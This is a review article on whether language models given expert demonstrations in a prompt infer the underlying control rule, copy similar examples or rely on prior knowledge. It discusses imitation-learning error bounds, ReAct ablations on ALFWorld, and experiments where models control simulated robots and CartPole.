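# Do language models infer the control rule behind demonstrations, or copy them? Positions, tests and evidence

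## Learning a controller from examples in a prompt

In-context imitation gets a language model to carry out a task by showing it recordings of an expert doing that task. The recordings go into the prompt, the text (and often images) that the model receives before it responds. The model then has to do the task itself, such as moving a robot arm, balancing a pole or finishing a text game. This is a kind of in-context learning, in which the contents of the prompt change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to a given prompt.

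The method sometimes works, and when it does, it is hard to say why. A model that moves the arm correctly after seeing an expert do it may have worked out the rule behind the expert's movements, copied what the expert did at a similar moment, or already been able to do the task.

### The terms, with a shower as the example

A person in a shower turns the tap to get the water warm. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the temperature in the pipes, the boiler's setting and whether a neighbour has just opened a tap. The person observes only how the water feels. Hugging Face's *Glossary* defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. An action is a turn of the tap. An episode is one shower, from the first turn to the last, and a step is one observation and the action that follows it.

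A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. "If the water is too cold, turn a little towards hot and wait a few seconds" is a policy. When the actions steer a physical or simulated system, as they do here, engineers also call the policy a controller.

The expert bather's policy is in the bather's head, so an onlooker can record only a demonstration, which is an episode of the expert's observations and actions: cold, quarter-turn left; cold, no turn; warm, no turn. The demonstration contains the policy's outputs in the few situations that came up, and many different policies would have produced the same three steps.

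### From a recording to a prompt

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) uses a very plain prompt format for six tasks, including chess, tic-tac-toe and a simulated running cheetah. The simplest task is a walled grid on which a player has to reach a target. Every prompt opens with the same general preamble, in which the model is told that it can "identify a policy exposed by demonstrations and reproduce it in a new situation". The prompt does not explain the rules of the game. The demonstrations follow, written as lines of "Observation: …" and "Action: …". In the grid task, the observation can be a picture, a drawing made of characters, or a pair of coordinates such as player [2, 7] and target [6, 2]. The action is "up", "down", "left" or "right". The expert always takes a shortest path, so the demonstration from that position has nine actions, four "down" and five "left". The prompt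 can hold up to 512 such episodes.

After the last demonstration a short phrase marks the start of the current situation, followed by a single observation with no action after it. From there the procedure is a loop:

1. The model produces text, and the surrounding software keeps whatever follows the word "Action:".
2. The game carries out that action and computes the new state. If the action is illegal, the software substitutes a random legal one.
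3. The software adds the action and the new observation to the end of the prompt.
4. The model receives the whole lengthened prompt and chooses again, until the player reaches the target or 25 steps have gone by.

The model receives no score. The cheetah task uses the same format, except that each observation is a list of 17 numbers (positions and velocities) and each action is a list of six.

Robot experiments follow the same loop with more components. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, to drive a simulated two-armed robot by direct control. This means the model picks each motion target itself, without a trained robot policy in between. At each decision, the model gets three camera images and the measured position of both arms. It outputs a position, an orientation and a gripper opening, which ordinary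 planning software turns into joint movements. In the default set-up, the arm moves for at most about 0.8 seconds before the model gets new observations, and an episode takes about 68 decisions on average.

Their demonstrations were either 16 still images from a successful episode, without the commands that produced them, or a text of about 16,000 characters listing arm poses, commands and outcomes. In both cases, they told the model that the recording came from a different episode and that it should follow the order and geometry instead of copying coordinates.

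Other groups have presented demonstrations differently. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra received ten demonstrations and had to cite the segments that informed each one-to-three-second stretch of movement. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model reads the recordings beforehand and compiles a package of notes, reference numbers, image indices and small programs, which the researchers freeze and supply in every test episode. The overview *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) covers several more systems, including RoboICL, which adds a lasting memory of the model's own interactions.

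The format of a recorded demonstration affects how a model can use it. A model given text coordinates can copy commands directly. Sixteen photographs without commands don't allow this, so a model that performs better with them must have got the movements from another source. Notes and programs may already contain a guess at the control rule, possibly one the model itself wrote in an earlier session.

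### Behaviour cloning, the trained alternative

Learning from demonstrations is much older than prompting. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. Its basic method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model's weights so that its actions match the expert's. This is ordinary prediction, with each recorded situation as the input and the expert's action as the right answer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) formalises the simplest version, in which the learner starts with a fixed class of candidate policies and picks the one that disagrees with the expert at the smallest fraction of recorded steps.

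After behaviour cloning, the policy is in the weights and the engineer can delete the demonstrations. A prompted model needs them in its context at every step, and without them it goes back to behaving as it did before. Behaviour cloning also has an explicit target, agreement with the recorded actions, and a known set of candidate policies. Nothing in the prompting set-up requires the model to match the expert, and nobody has specified which policies it is choosing among. This is a large part of why what a prompted model does is open to debate.

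One system can also combine the two methods. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, trained a network on sequences of expert episodes from a set of games, then gave it a handful of demonstrations from different games with no further training. The network learned in context because its training had prepared it to. Experimenters gave no such specialised preparation to the general-purpose models discussed here.

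### Why early errors cost more than late ones

Unlike a wrong answer in a quiz, a wrong turn of a shower tap affects the next decision, because it changes the water that the bather has to respond to. The expert never lets the water get near scalding, so the log doesn't show how to respond when it does. A beginner who overshoots has to guess, and may make things worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe this as the compounding error problem, in which small errors add up until the learner's path differs from the expert's by far more than its error rate on the expert's own path would suggest.

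*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. The bound covers episodes of T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. If the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the expert visits, then the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². A follow-up, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), notes that the bound is tight, because on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

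Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. They assume that the learner errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils T − t + 1 steps, including step t. Summing the product of these two quantities over all t gives the expected number of spoiled steps, which is roughly εT²/2 for small ε.

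Suppose the learner agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001) and an episode lasts 100 steps (T = 100). On 100 separate questions, it would make 0.1 errors on average. In a sequence, it loses 4.9 steps on average, and the upper bound, εT², is 10. Doubling the episode length doubles the average errors on separate questions to 0.2, but nearly quadruples the average lost steps to 18.8.

For many tasks, "completely lost" is too pessimistic an assumption. A controller can recover from running a shower too hot for a moment, though a robot can't recover from dropping an egg. For recoverable tasks, Ross and colleagues prove a milder bound than Ross and Bagnell's. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. Here ε has to be the error rate in the situations the learner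 itself gets into, which is harder to keep low.

Rajaraman and colleagues later proved that without further assumptions no learner can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert as it goes. Foster and colleagues then showed that the growth is linear for a deterministic expert when a single policy is used at every step and trained with logarithmic loss. For continuous actions, such as the position of a gripper, Simchowitz and colleagues constructed systems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even though disturbances in those systems die out on their own. Committing to several actions at a time helped in their simulations. Imitation may therefore be harder for a robot arm than in a text game with a short list of commands.

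It is less clear how far these limits apply to a language model. The upper bound of εT² holds for any policy, whether prompted or trained. But the impossibility results assume a learner that has only the expert's data. Rajaraman and colleagues derive part of their lower bound from the learner not knowing where its actions lead in unvisited states, and they show that a learner that does know can beat the quadratic rate. Simchowitz and colleagues also assume that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics. A language model has read a good deal about showers, so these results may not apply to it. How badly its errors compound depends on what it does when no line of the log matches the current situation.

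### The question

The literature contains three explanations for how a language model with fixed weights chooses an action in a situation that none of the task demonstrations in its prompt covers.

- Copying: the model chooses an action because it appeared in a similar-looking part of a demonstration.
- Rule inference: the model works out from the demonstrations a rule that also gives correct actions in situations they do not show.
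- Prior knowledge: the model relies on what it can do from training and instructions alone, which a demonstration may only bring to the fore.

The purest form of copying is a lookup table. Raparthy and colleagues built one for comparison, which stores each state in the demonstration with the expert's action and cannot supply an action for any other state. A language model could copy more loosely by using the action from the most similar state in the demonstration. *VICTR*, a recent paper, points to prior knowledge instead and hypothesizes that Astra already uses the current observation and the instruction to plan what an unfamiliar task requires.

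A model may combine copying, inferring a rule and drawing on its training. Asked to put a mug on a shelf, it could copy the order of the steps from the recording, infer from several recordings that the expert always grips the side away from the handle, and use its training to identify the mug. It could also copy while the scene resembles the demonstration and switch to another method when it doesn't. So it often makes sense to ask how much each method contributes to a given task. Success on the task as demonstrated is weak evidence of this, because all three methods can succeed when conditions haven't changed.

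Copying, inferring a rule and relying on general knowledge can lead to different results when conditions change. If the water enters the pipes colder in winter, copying the quarter-turn gives a lukewarm shower, while the rule "turn towards hot as long as it feels cold" still works. If the new bathroom has a tap that turns the other way, a model that copies will turn it towards cold. A model that inferred a rule will do well if the rule was to make the water hotter and badly if it was to turn left, and the old log fits both rules. A model that relies on its general knowledge of showers can handle either bathroom, with or without the log, and has trouble mainly with showers so unusual that it would need a demonstration. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make a related point about trained imitators. Methods that infer the goal behind an expert's actions tend to carry over better when the task or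 the environment's dynamics change than methods that reproduce how the expert acts.

Which demonstrations are worth paying for depends on which explanation is right. If a model mostly copies, it needs a recording close to every arrangement of objects it will face, and new recordings whenever the gripper or the camera changes. If it infers rules, a few recordings are enough, provided they differ in ways that reveal the rule. If it relies on prior knowledge, the recordings may be a waste of money. Using existing recordings also costs money, because the model has to reread them at every decision. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, adding the text demonstration raised the average cost of an episode from $4.94 to $5.84.

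## The view that models copy the examples

The most detailed case for copying comes from Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University. They studied ReAct, a popular way of prompting a model to reason in writing between its actions. They tested it on a text game in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma et al., 2024), then added more models and a simulated shopping website in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri et al., 2025).

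Both versions conclude that the models' apparent reasoning comes from "exemplar-query similarity and approximate retrieval rather than any inherent reasoning abilities". An exemplar is a solved example in the prompt, and the query is the task the model has to do. On this view, the model imitates the example most like its own task, with small changes. This is looser than a lookup table, because the objects and rooms in the task differ from those in the example. The mechanism could be induction heads, which are parts of a network that match the current text to an earlier occurrence and repeat what followed.

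### How ReAct works

ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a "think" action to those a game already allows. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the task may be to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The player has to go to a cabinet to learn what it contains. The model might begin with a thought that lists likely places for the bottle, and the game replies "OK". The model then goes to the first cabinet, gets a description of the contents, and keeps searching, with further thoughts along the way, until it finds the bottle.

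The prompt contains two solved examples in the same style. ALFWorld has six types of task: Put, Clean, Heat, Cool, Examine (look at an object under a lamp) and PutTwo. In the standard set-up, both examples share the test's task type, so a Put test follows two Put examples with different objects and rooms.

In tests by Yao and colleagues, Google's PaLM model had a 71% success rate when the examples included thoughts and 45% when they didn't, which seemed to show that written reasoning helps. Bhambri and colleagues kept the test tasks the same but changed where the thoughts appeared in the examples, what they contained, and how closely the examples resembled the test. They tested GPT-3.5 on 134 tasks. To save money, they tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60, so a success rate near 50% for those two models has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. All these models date from 2024 or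 earlier.

ALFWorld success rates (%) from Bhambri and colleagues:

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts removed | 34.3 | 44 | 70 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40 | 50 |
| Gathered, without names of objects or places | 41 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
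| Thoughts replaced by a placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10 | 50 |
| New goal location, pointless steps added | 30 | 42.5 | 20 | 46.6 |
| Shortest route only, no searching | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

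### Moving and replacing the thoughts

Moving ReAct's thoughts from between the actions into one block at the start of each example improved the results of all three OpenAI models. Claude's results dropped slightly, but within the margin of error. This suggests that ReAct does not work because its thoughts come between actions. GPT-4 did best with no thoughts, at 70% against 26.7%.

The content of the thoughts mattered less than ReAct's supporters would expect. When a placebo line, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", replaced every thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did slightly better than with real thoughts. Claude fell from 56.6% to 30%, so the paper's summary, "minimally influenced", is too strong for that model. The models' own thoughts were often of little use to them. After GPT-3.5 Instruct produced a thought, its next action was invalid 40% of the time.

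Agents trained to write out their reasoning show a related pattern. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, replaced an agent's reasoning with a random text that supported a different action. The longer the agent had trained, the more often it kept to the action it would have chosen from the prompt alone. The agent's own reasoning still helped, by a margin that stayed roughly constant over training.

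Bhambri and colleagues print a sample run in which the examples' thoughts mentioned only "the object" and "the desired location", and the test was to put a pencil on a shelf. The model repeated the example's thought word for word and then completed the task. It can't have copied all of the actions, though, since the example was about an apple and a side table.

### Changing the task in the examples

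The main evidence for copying is the last row of the table, where no model scored above 7% when both examples came from another task type. The researchers estimate that the task types share up to 80% of their actions, and the house works the same way in all of them, so they expected a model that reasons to handle a task of a different type from its examples.

They also tested GPT-3.5 Instruct on pairs of tasks that seem to need very little generalisation. They report that success fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed Put and the test was PutTwo, which requires doing the same thing twice. Success on a Put test fell from 18% to 0% with Heat examples, even though those examples include picking up an object and putting it somewhere.

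Adding irrelevant examples did much less damage than removing relevant ones. The three models that could fit six examples in the prompt, one of each type, scored about the same as they did with the standard two. Having one example from the wrong type clearly hurt only GPT-3.5 Instruct. We would expect these results from a model that finds the matching example and imitates it.

### Choosing demonstrations by similarity

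If similarity matters this much, choosing a more similar demonstration for each test should help. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*. They used GPT-4o on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate nine simulated everyday apps for things like email, payments and music.

They first had the agent solve 141 practice tasks, with retries and an automatic check, and kept the successful episodes. A text encoder then turned every task description into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The system compared each test task's vector with those of the practice tasks using cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. It placed the full episode from the most similar practice task before the test task in the prompt and kept it there at every step.

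Without a demonstration, the agent completed 35.1% of the 168 standard test tasks. Showing it one episode of the most similar task raised this to 64.0%, while showing it a fixed, human-written episode raised it to 50.6%. The paper's introduction gives the advantage of the similar episode over the fixed one as 16 points, but its results table gives 13.4.

Similarity explains only part of those 13.4 points, because the fixed episode also had a different author. A randomly chosen episode from the agent's own collection gave 58.9%. About 24 of the 29 points therefore came from having any episode from that collection, and choosing the most similar one added five. Choosing the most similar episode improved reliability more, raising the share of tasks that the agent solved in repeated runs from 43.5% with a random episode to 57.1%.

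On ALFWorld, choosing demonstrations by overall similarity barely helped. In *DICE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that standard ReAct with GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.5%, and that picking the nearest neighbours raised this to 58.2%. The gain may be small because the standard examples already match the test task's type. Their own method, which picks new demonstrations at every step, reached 67.9%.

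*DICE* assumes that a demonstration mixes knowledge that carries over to the new task with details that don't. In theory, it picks the demonstration d that minimises I(d; K) − βI(K; A), where K is the transferable knowledge in d, A is the agent's next action, I measures how much information two things share, and β sets the balance between the terms. The first term penalises surplus detail, and the second rewards knowledge that helps predict the action. In practice, a small language model summarises the transferable part of each demonstration and of the current situation, and the system picks the closest match. If changing demonstrations midway helps, that would suggest that the match to the whole task isn't all that counts, but a model could use a better-matched moment either to copy an action or to work out what to do.

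Other work links similarity to an agent's mistakes as well as its successes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave agents a memory of past attempts and put those most similar to the new task into the prompt. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. That alone is weak evidence, because similar tasks tend to have similar answers, but the effect of bad memories is stronger evidence. When a GPT-4o-mini driving agent stored all its attempts, including the failures, it succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% with a small fixed memory and 50.9% when it stored only correct attempts.

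*Evo-Memory* (2025) found that a memory of earlier tasks helped more in collections whose tasks were more alike. The correlation between similarity and benefit was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Relevant examples help a rule learner too

Better performance with similar demonstrations doesn't prove that a model copies them. Relevant examples contain more evidence about the rule, so a learner that infers rules should also do better with them. For example, a person who wants to heat an apple in an unfamiliar kitchen learns more from watching someone heat a potato than from watching someone put away the cutlery, even if the person never copies anything.

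Suppose a learner is weighing two policies, π₁ and π₂, after observing demonstrations D. By Bayes' rule,

P(π₁ | D) / P(π₂ | D) = [P(D | π₁) / P(D | π₂)] × [P(π₁) / P(π₂)].

If the policies behave identically in every demonstrated situation, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the learner keeps whatever preference it had before. The rule is then not identifiable, meaning that the demonstrations do not contain enough information to single it out among those considered. Reasoning about D cannot supply the missing information, although prior knowledge might.

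The result with both examples from another type has this problem. ALFWorld has separate commands for heating, cleaning and cooling, and the standard ReAct prompt doesn't list them. In five of the six pairings Bhambri and colleagues used, the examples lacked a command the test needed. Heat tests came with Put examples, which don't contain the heating command, and Put tests came with Examine examples, in which the player never puts anything down. The other three pairings were Clean tests with Cool examples, Cool tests with PutTwo examples, and Examine tests with Clean examples. Only PutTwo tests, which came with Heat examples, had all the commands they needed. Even a perfect rule learner would have had to guess a command in the other five pairings, so the drop to single digits is poor evidence for copying.

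Testing PutTwo tasks with Put examples should be a better test, since it needs no new command. But the reported fall from 52% to 9% doesn't fit the usual number of PutTwo tasks. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) counts 17 PutTwo tasks and 23 Heat tasks in the standard test set. One success in 17 is 6% and two are 12%, so 9% isn't a possible score on PutTwo. On the 23 Heat tasks, 12 successes make 52% and 2 make 9%. Unless the researchers used a different set of tasks, the fall appears to come from Heat tests with Put examples, which lacked the heating command. The fall from 18% to 0% would likewise fit PutTwo tests with Heat examples, where 18% is 3 successes out of 17. The objection about missing commands wouldn't apply to that comparison, but it concerns only three tasks.

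The synonym test has a different flaw. The researchers replaced words automatically, and in the example they print, replacing "pen" also changed the command "open" to "oballpointpen", which the game doesn't accept. Copying that command would explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 1.6%, but a model that inferred rules and trusted the example would make the same mistake. GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude lost only 3 and 7 points. If they received the same corrupted text, they presumably opened fridges and cabinets with a command that wasn't in the examples, which is evidence against copying for those two models.

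Examples that go straight to the object also give a rule learner less information, because they don't show how to search. Three of the four models in the table did worse with these examples, as both explanations predict. GPT-4 improved from 26.7% to 53.3%, which neither explanation accounts for well.

The results on thoughts hold up better, at least for the OpenAI models. They show that success doesn't depend much on useful written reasoning between actions. But they don't settle whether models infer the rule or copy the examples, because a model can follow a rule without writing it down.

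The AppWorld results are also inconclusive. Its harder test set includes apps that appear in none of the demonstrations. With two well-chosen episodes, the agent still scored 38.7% on this set, against 33.6% with the fixed one. It can't have copied how to use the new apps, but it could have copied a general routine, such as looking up an app's documentation first. On the standard test, the agent scored 65.8% when the system picked the two episodes jointly, to cover more of what the task needs, and 64.9% when it picked the two best individual matches by the same similarity measure. A learner that combines evidence should benefit from joint selection, but the difference is too small to show much.

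### Baselines, output format and newer models

Bhambri and colleagues didn't run the same tests on the model without any demonstrations (a zero-shot baseline), so it is unclear how the 5% result with the wrong examples compares with having none.

Their scores also depend heavily on whether the model's output is in the right format. GPT-4o got 0% on ALFWorld in every condition because it added explanations to its commands and the game rejected them. The Claude models got 0% until the researchers added an instruction to output only the action, and the same instruction reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1%. Wang, Wu and colleagues got 57.5% from GPT-3.5 Turbo with standard ReAct, about twice the 27.6% in the table. On the shopping website they got 28%, compared with 1%, so the near-zero shopping results probably reflect the set-up more than copying.

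Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of ablations on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models can have the same formatting trouble. In *Embodied Task Planning*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 produced so many malformed commands under ReAct that they have no ALFWorld score. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones below, averaged 61% with standard ReAct.

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment. They divided ALFWorld's task types into easy and hard, then gave Ministral 3-8B, a small model, retrieved examples from only one group at a time, without changing its weights. They fixed two of the problems above by listing the form of every command in the prompt and running a zero-shot baseline.

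Without examples, the model solved none of the hard tasks. With one, two or four examples of easy tasks, it solved 5%, 11% and 7% of the hard tasks. With the same numbers of hard-task examples, it solved 34%, 47% and 63%. Missing commands can't explain this gap, so the gap is better evidence of poor generalisation than the original study provides. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to the much stronger models of late 2026.

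Transfer in the other direction worked much better. One hard-task example raised success on easy tasks from 8% to 36%, close to the 43% from one easy-task example. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that hard tasks often contain easy ones as parts. A model could copy the relevant part or infer a rule that covers both tasks.

Failure on a new type of task is also weak evidence of how the model succeeded on the old one. The model could have inferred a good rule for cleaning a plate and still not know how to heat an apple. Better evidence for copying would be mistakes that only a copier makes, such as going to the cabinet where the example's spray bottle was when the current room's description puts the bottle elsewhere. Such copying might also explain why demonstrations sometimes lower a robot's success. A copying baseline, like the one in the text-game study *HERO'S JOURNEY*, also helps by measuring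 how well copying alone works.

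## The view that models work out the rule behind the examples

Suppose a prompt contains "2 7 4, 7 2; 9 1 6, 1 9; 3 8 5," and a model has to continue it. The right answer is "8 3", because the rule is to swap the first two numbers and drop the third. A model can't copy that answer from the examples, since it isn't in them.

*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses puzzles of this kind to argue that a language model can pick up an abstract pattern from its prompt and extend it, whatever the symbols stand for. If so, an expert's control policy is one such pattern, and a model that has read enough observations and actions could continue it in a new situation.

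They generated puzzles by chaining operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating symbols, and gave them to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. It solved 92% of the puzzles with eight symbols and seven operations. With 32 symbols, it was always right when the task was to copy the sequence unchanged, but was right only 74% of the time with one operation to apply and 32% with three. So the model could do more than copy, but rules were much harder for it on long inputs.

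The researchers also replaced the digits with random tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), such as "falls" and "Chev". On the puzzles with eight symbols and seven operations, the success rate fell from 92% to 49%. Knowledge of numbers can't explain the remaining 49%, so this is good evidence that the model worked out some rules from the examples. Still, Mirchandani and colleagues cite earlier work which found that generalisation from a prompt tends to rest on similarity to the examples, while generalisation from training tends to rest on rules.

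### A controller made of whole numbers

A language model may process "86" in control data as one token in one place and as two in another, which hides patterns in the digits. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore scaled each measurement to a whole number, usually between 0 and 100, that the model processes as a single token.

One of their tasks was CartPole, a standard test for controllers. A cart carries a hinged pole, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. They wrote each episode as a line such as "52: 40 50, 1, 40 54, 2". The 52 is the total reward, here the number of steps the pole stayed up. Each pair gives the pole's angle and velocity, and the single digits are pushes to the left (1) or right (2).

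To get better episodes from worse ones, the researchers listed the earlier episodes from lowest reward to highest, then started a new line with a reward higher than any so far. The model had to supply actions to match that reward. After the episode, the software replaced the requested reward with the actual one and added the line to the collection.

In the simplest task, a robot arm had to bring a marker to a cup. The prompt contained four versions of one successful movement that stopped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way to the cup and had rewards of roughly 70 to 90. When asked for a reward of 100, text-davinci-003 could to some extent produce a path that ended closer to the cup than any of the four. But the four paths differed only in how far they went, so the model only had to continue a trend.

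Finding a goal on a nine-by-nine grid was harder. The prompt began with 20 random walks, and no model could improve on them immediately. Over 50 episodes of its own, text-davinci-003 consistently found the goal, while weaker models sometimes kept repeating poor routes from the prompt.

In CartPole, the first 100 episodes were random and the models controlled the next 100. In those, the pole stayed up longer on average, and text-davinci-003 began to rock the cart left and right to keep the pole balanced. The prompt contained only numbers, so the model probably didn't recognise the task from its training.

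### Prompting a robot to walk

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 control of a simulated four-legged robot. GPT-4 output a target position for each of the 12 joints ten times per simulated second, and a standard low-level controller moved the joints to those positions. The simulation paused while GPT-4 responded.

The prompt described the task in words, including what each number meant, the order of the joints and how the control system worked. It also listed the last 50 observations and actions, about five seconds of walking, as whole numbers from 0 to 200. At first, these came from a controller that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). As the robot walked, GPT-4's own actions gradually replaced the controller's.

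With this prompt, the robot walked on flat and uneven ground and recovered from a near fall. None of the other models tested, including GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, could make it walk.

They then removed parts of the prompt and ran five ten-second trials of each version. The robot did best with the full description and had very little chance of walking without it, even with the recorded steps in the prompt. Lengthening the history from 0 to 10, 30 and 50 steps also helped, but a history of actions without observations wasn't enough. In 20-second trials with fewer observations, the success rate was 60% when the numbers were written as positive whole numbers and zero when they were left as the original decimals.

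GPT-4 needed a description, which suggests that it used information from its training about robots or walking to interpret the numbers. It also did better with a longer history, which suggests that it learned something from the recorded steps, but that could have been either a rule or a set of actions to copy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues expected GPT-4 to imitate the trained controller, much as in behaviour cloning. But given the same observations, GPT-4 chose noticeably different joint positions from the controller, and its positions followed a more regular rhythm. The researchers conclude that the model learns differently and credit it with "an ability to understand underlying physical principles". Copying could also produce this regularity. After five seconds, the history contains only GPT-4's own actions, and a model that repeats what it did one stride ago will walk very regularly. The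 study doesn't compare GPT-4 with a controller that reuses the action from the most similar recorded step, so it can't establish whether GPT-4 inferred a rule or copied.

Far stronger models have since replaced the ones used in both studies. Van der Merwe and Jha (2025), in *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*, applied in-context learning to tasks in which a robot handles moving objects. Researchers at Berkeley have a patent pending on a method for predicting a robot's actions from examples in the prompt, which the University of California advertises as a way to handle unseen tasks without retraining. According to the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026), robotics now provides the clearest evidence that language models can work inside a control loop. The direct-control experiments with GPT-6 Astra belong to the same line of work.

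### A strategy that the model writes down and revises

When a model outputs only actions, an observer has to guess at the rule behind them. Carvalho and Nolfi (2025), in *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, had models state the rule instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the body, the sensors and the goal, and proposes a strategy.
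2. It turns the strategy into if-then rules, and the rules into a short Python program that gives an action for every observation.
3. The program controls the system for 10 or 20 episodes with varied starting conditions, without further help from the model.
4. The model receives its current, previous and best strategies with their scores, along with the last 20 steps of one episode, and revises the rules.

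The last two steps repeat, after a new translation into code, for 50 to 500 rounds depending on the task. There is no expert, so all the evidence comes from the model's own attempts.

Carvalho and Nolfi altered CartPole to prevent models from reusing a memorised solution. In one version they renumbered the two actions, and in the other they also rescaled the observations to whole numbers between −50 and 50. They left details such as the pole's length out of the description. The other tasks were standard, such as swinging up a pendulum or driving an underpowered car out of a valley.

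Average scores over ten runs (higher is better), with typical scores for reinforcement learning as given by Carvalho and Nolfi:

| Task | GPT-oss 120B, first | GPT-oss 120B, best | Qwen2.5 72B, first | Qwen2.5 72B, best | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, actions renumbered | 344.3 | 500 | 43.1 | 425.3 | 500 |
| CartPole, observations also rescaled | 246.0 | 500 | 18.3 | 500 | 500 |
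| Inverted Pendulum | 12.5 | 738.6 | 5.1 | 829.7 | 950 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −77.3 | −500 | −108.2 | −138 |
| Mountain Car, three actions | −200 | −111.5 | −200 | −166.2 | −110 |
| Mountain Car, continuous force | −99.9 | 94.8 | −56.3 | 62.2 | 90 |
| Pendulum | −1,725.4 | −190.3 | −1,334.8 | −911.8 | −263 |

GPT-oss beat the typical trained score on three tasks and nearly matched it on a fourth. Luck probably inflates the best scores a little, because each is the highest among many programs tested on only 10 or 20 episodes.

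One CartPole run with Qwen2.5 shows how the revision works. The first program pushed the cart right when the pole leaned right and left when it leaned left. Its rules about speeds and the ends of the track applied only when the pole was exactly vertical. It kept the pole up for about 50 of 500 steps, and the next versions scored 116, 297 and 500. The version that scored 500 gave the pole's angular velocity priority over its angle. This makes sense because a pole that leans right but is already swinging back doesn't need another push.

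However, the model made mistakes when commenting on its data. For example, it described a pole at an angle of −7 as tilting to the right, although negative values meant left. Carvalho and Nolfi found mistakes of this kind in every run, so a better rule doesn't always come from a correct analysis.

They also tested which information the revisions depended on, using the smaller GPT-oss 20B on the pendulum. Results were moderately worse without the sensor data and drastically worse without any information about earlier attempts. The model learned something from the sensor data, but it could make a good deal of progress from its old strategies and their scores.

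Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that the models "engage in genuine problem-solving", because most first attempts scored poorly and a memorised controller would have scored well. This is persuasive for Qwen2.5. But in four of its ten runs with renumbered actions, GPT-oss wrote a perfect controller on the first attempt, before it had any data, so it must have relied on prior knowledge. Renumbering the actions also doesn't change the physics, so a model that knows to move the cart under the falling pole can still use that knowledge.

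### Doing better than the examples

The strongest argument for rule inference in these studies is that models improve on the episodes in their prompts. If every episode in the prompt fails and the model then succeeds, it can't have copied a successful episode. It needs some basis for choosing how to change its actions, and a rule that links actions to their results would provide one.

But a model that only copies can improve too. It can join the good part of one episode to the good part of another. Its copying errors can also help if the software fills the prompt with the highest-scoring episodes, as it did in Mirchandani and colleagues' grid task. Occasionally an error will raise the score, and the software keeps that episode and drops lower-scoring ones. Performance then rises, although the model never works out why anything helped.

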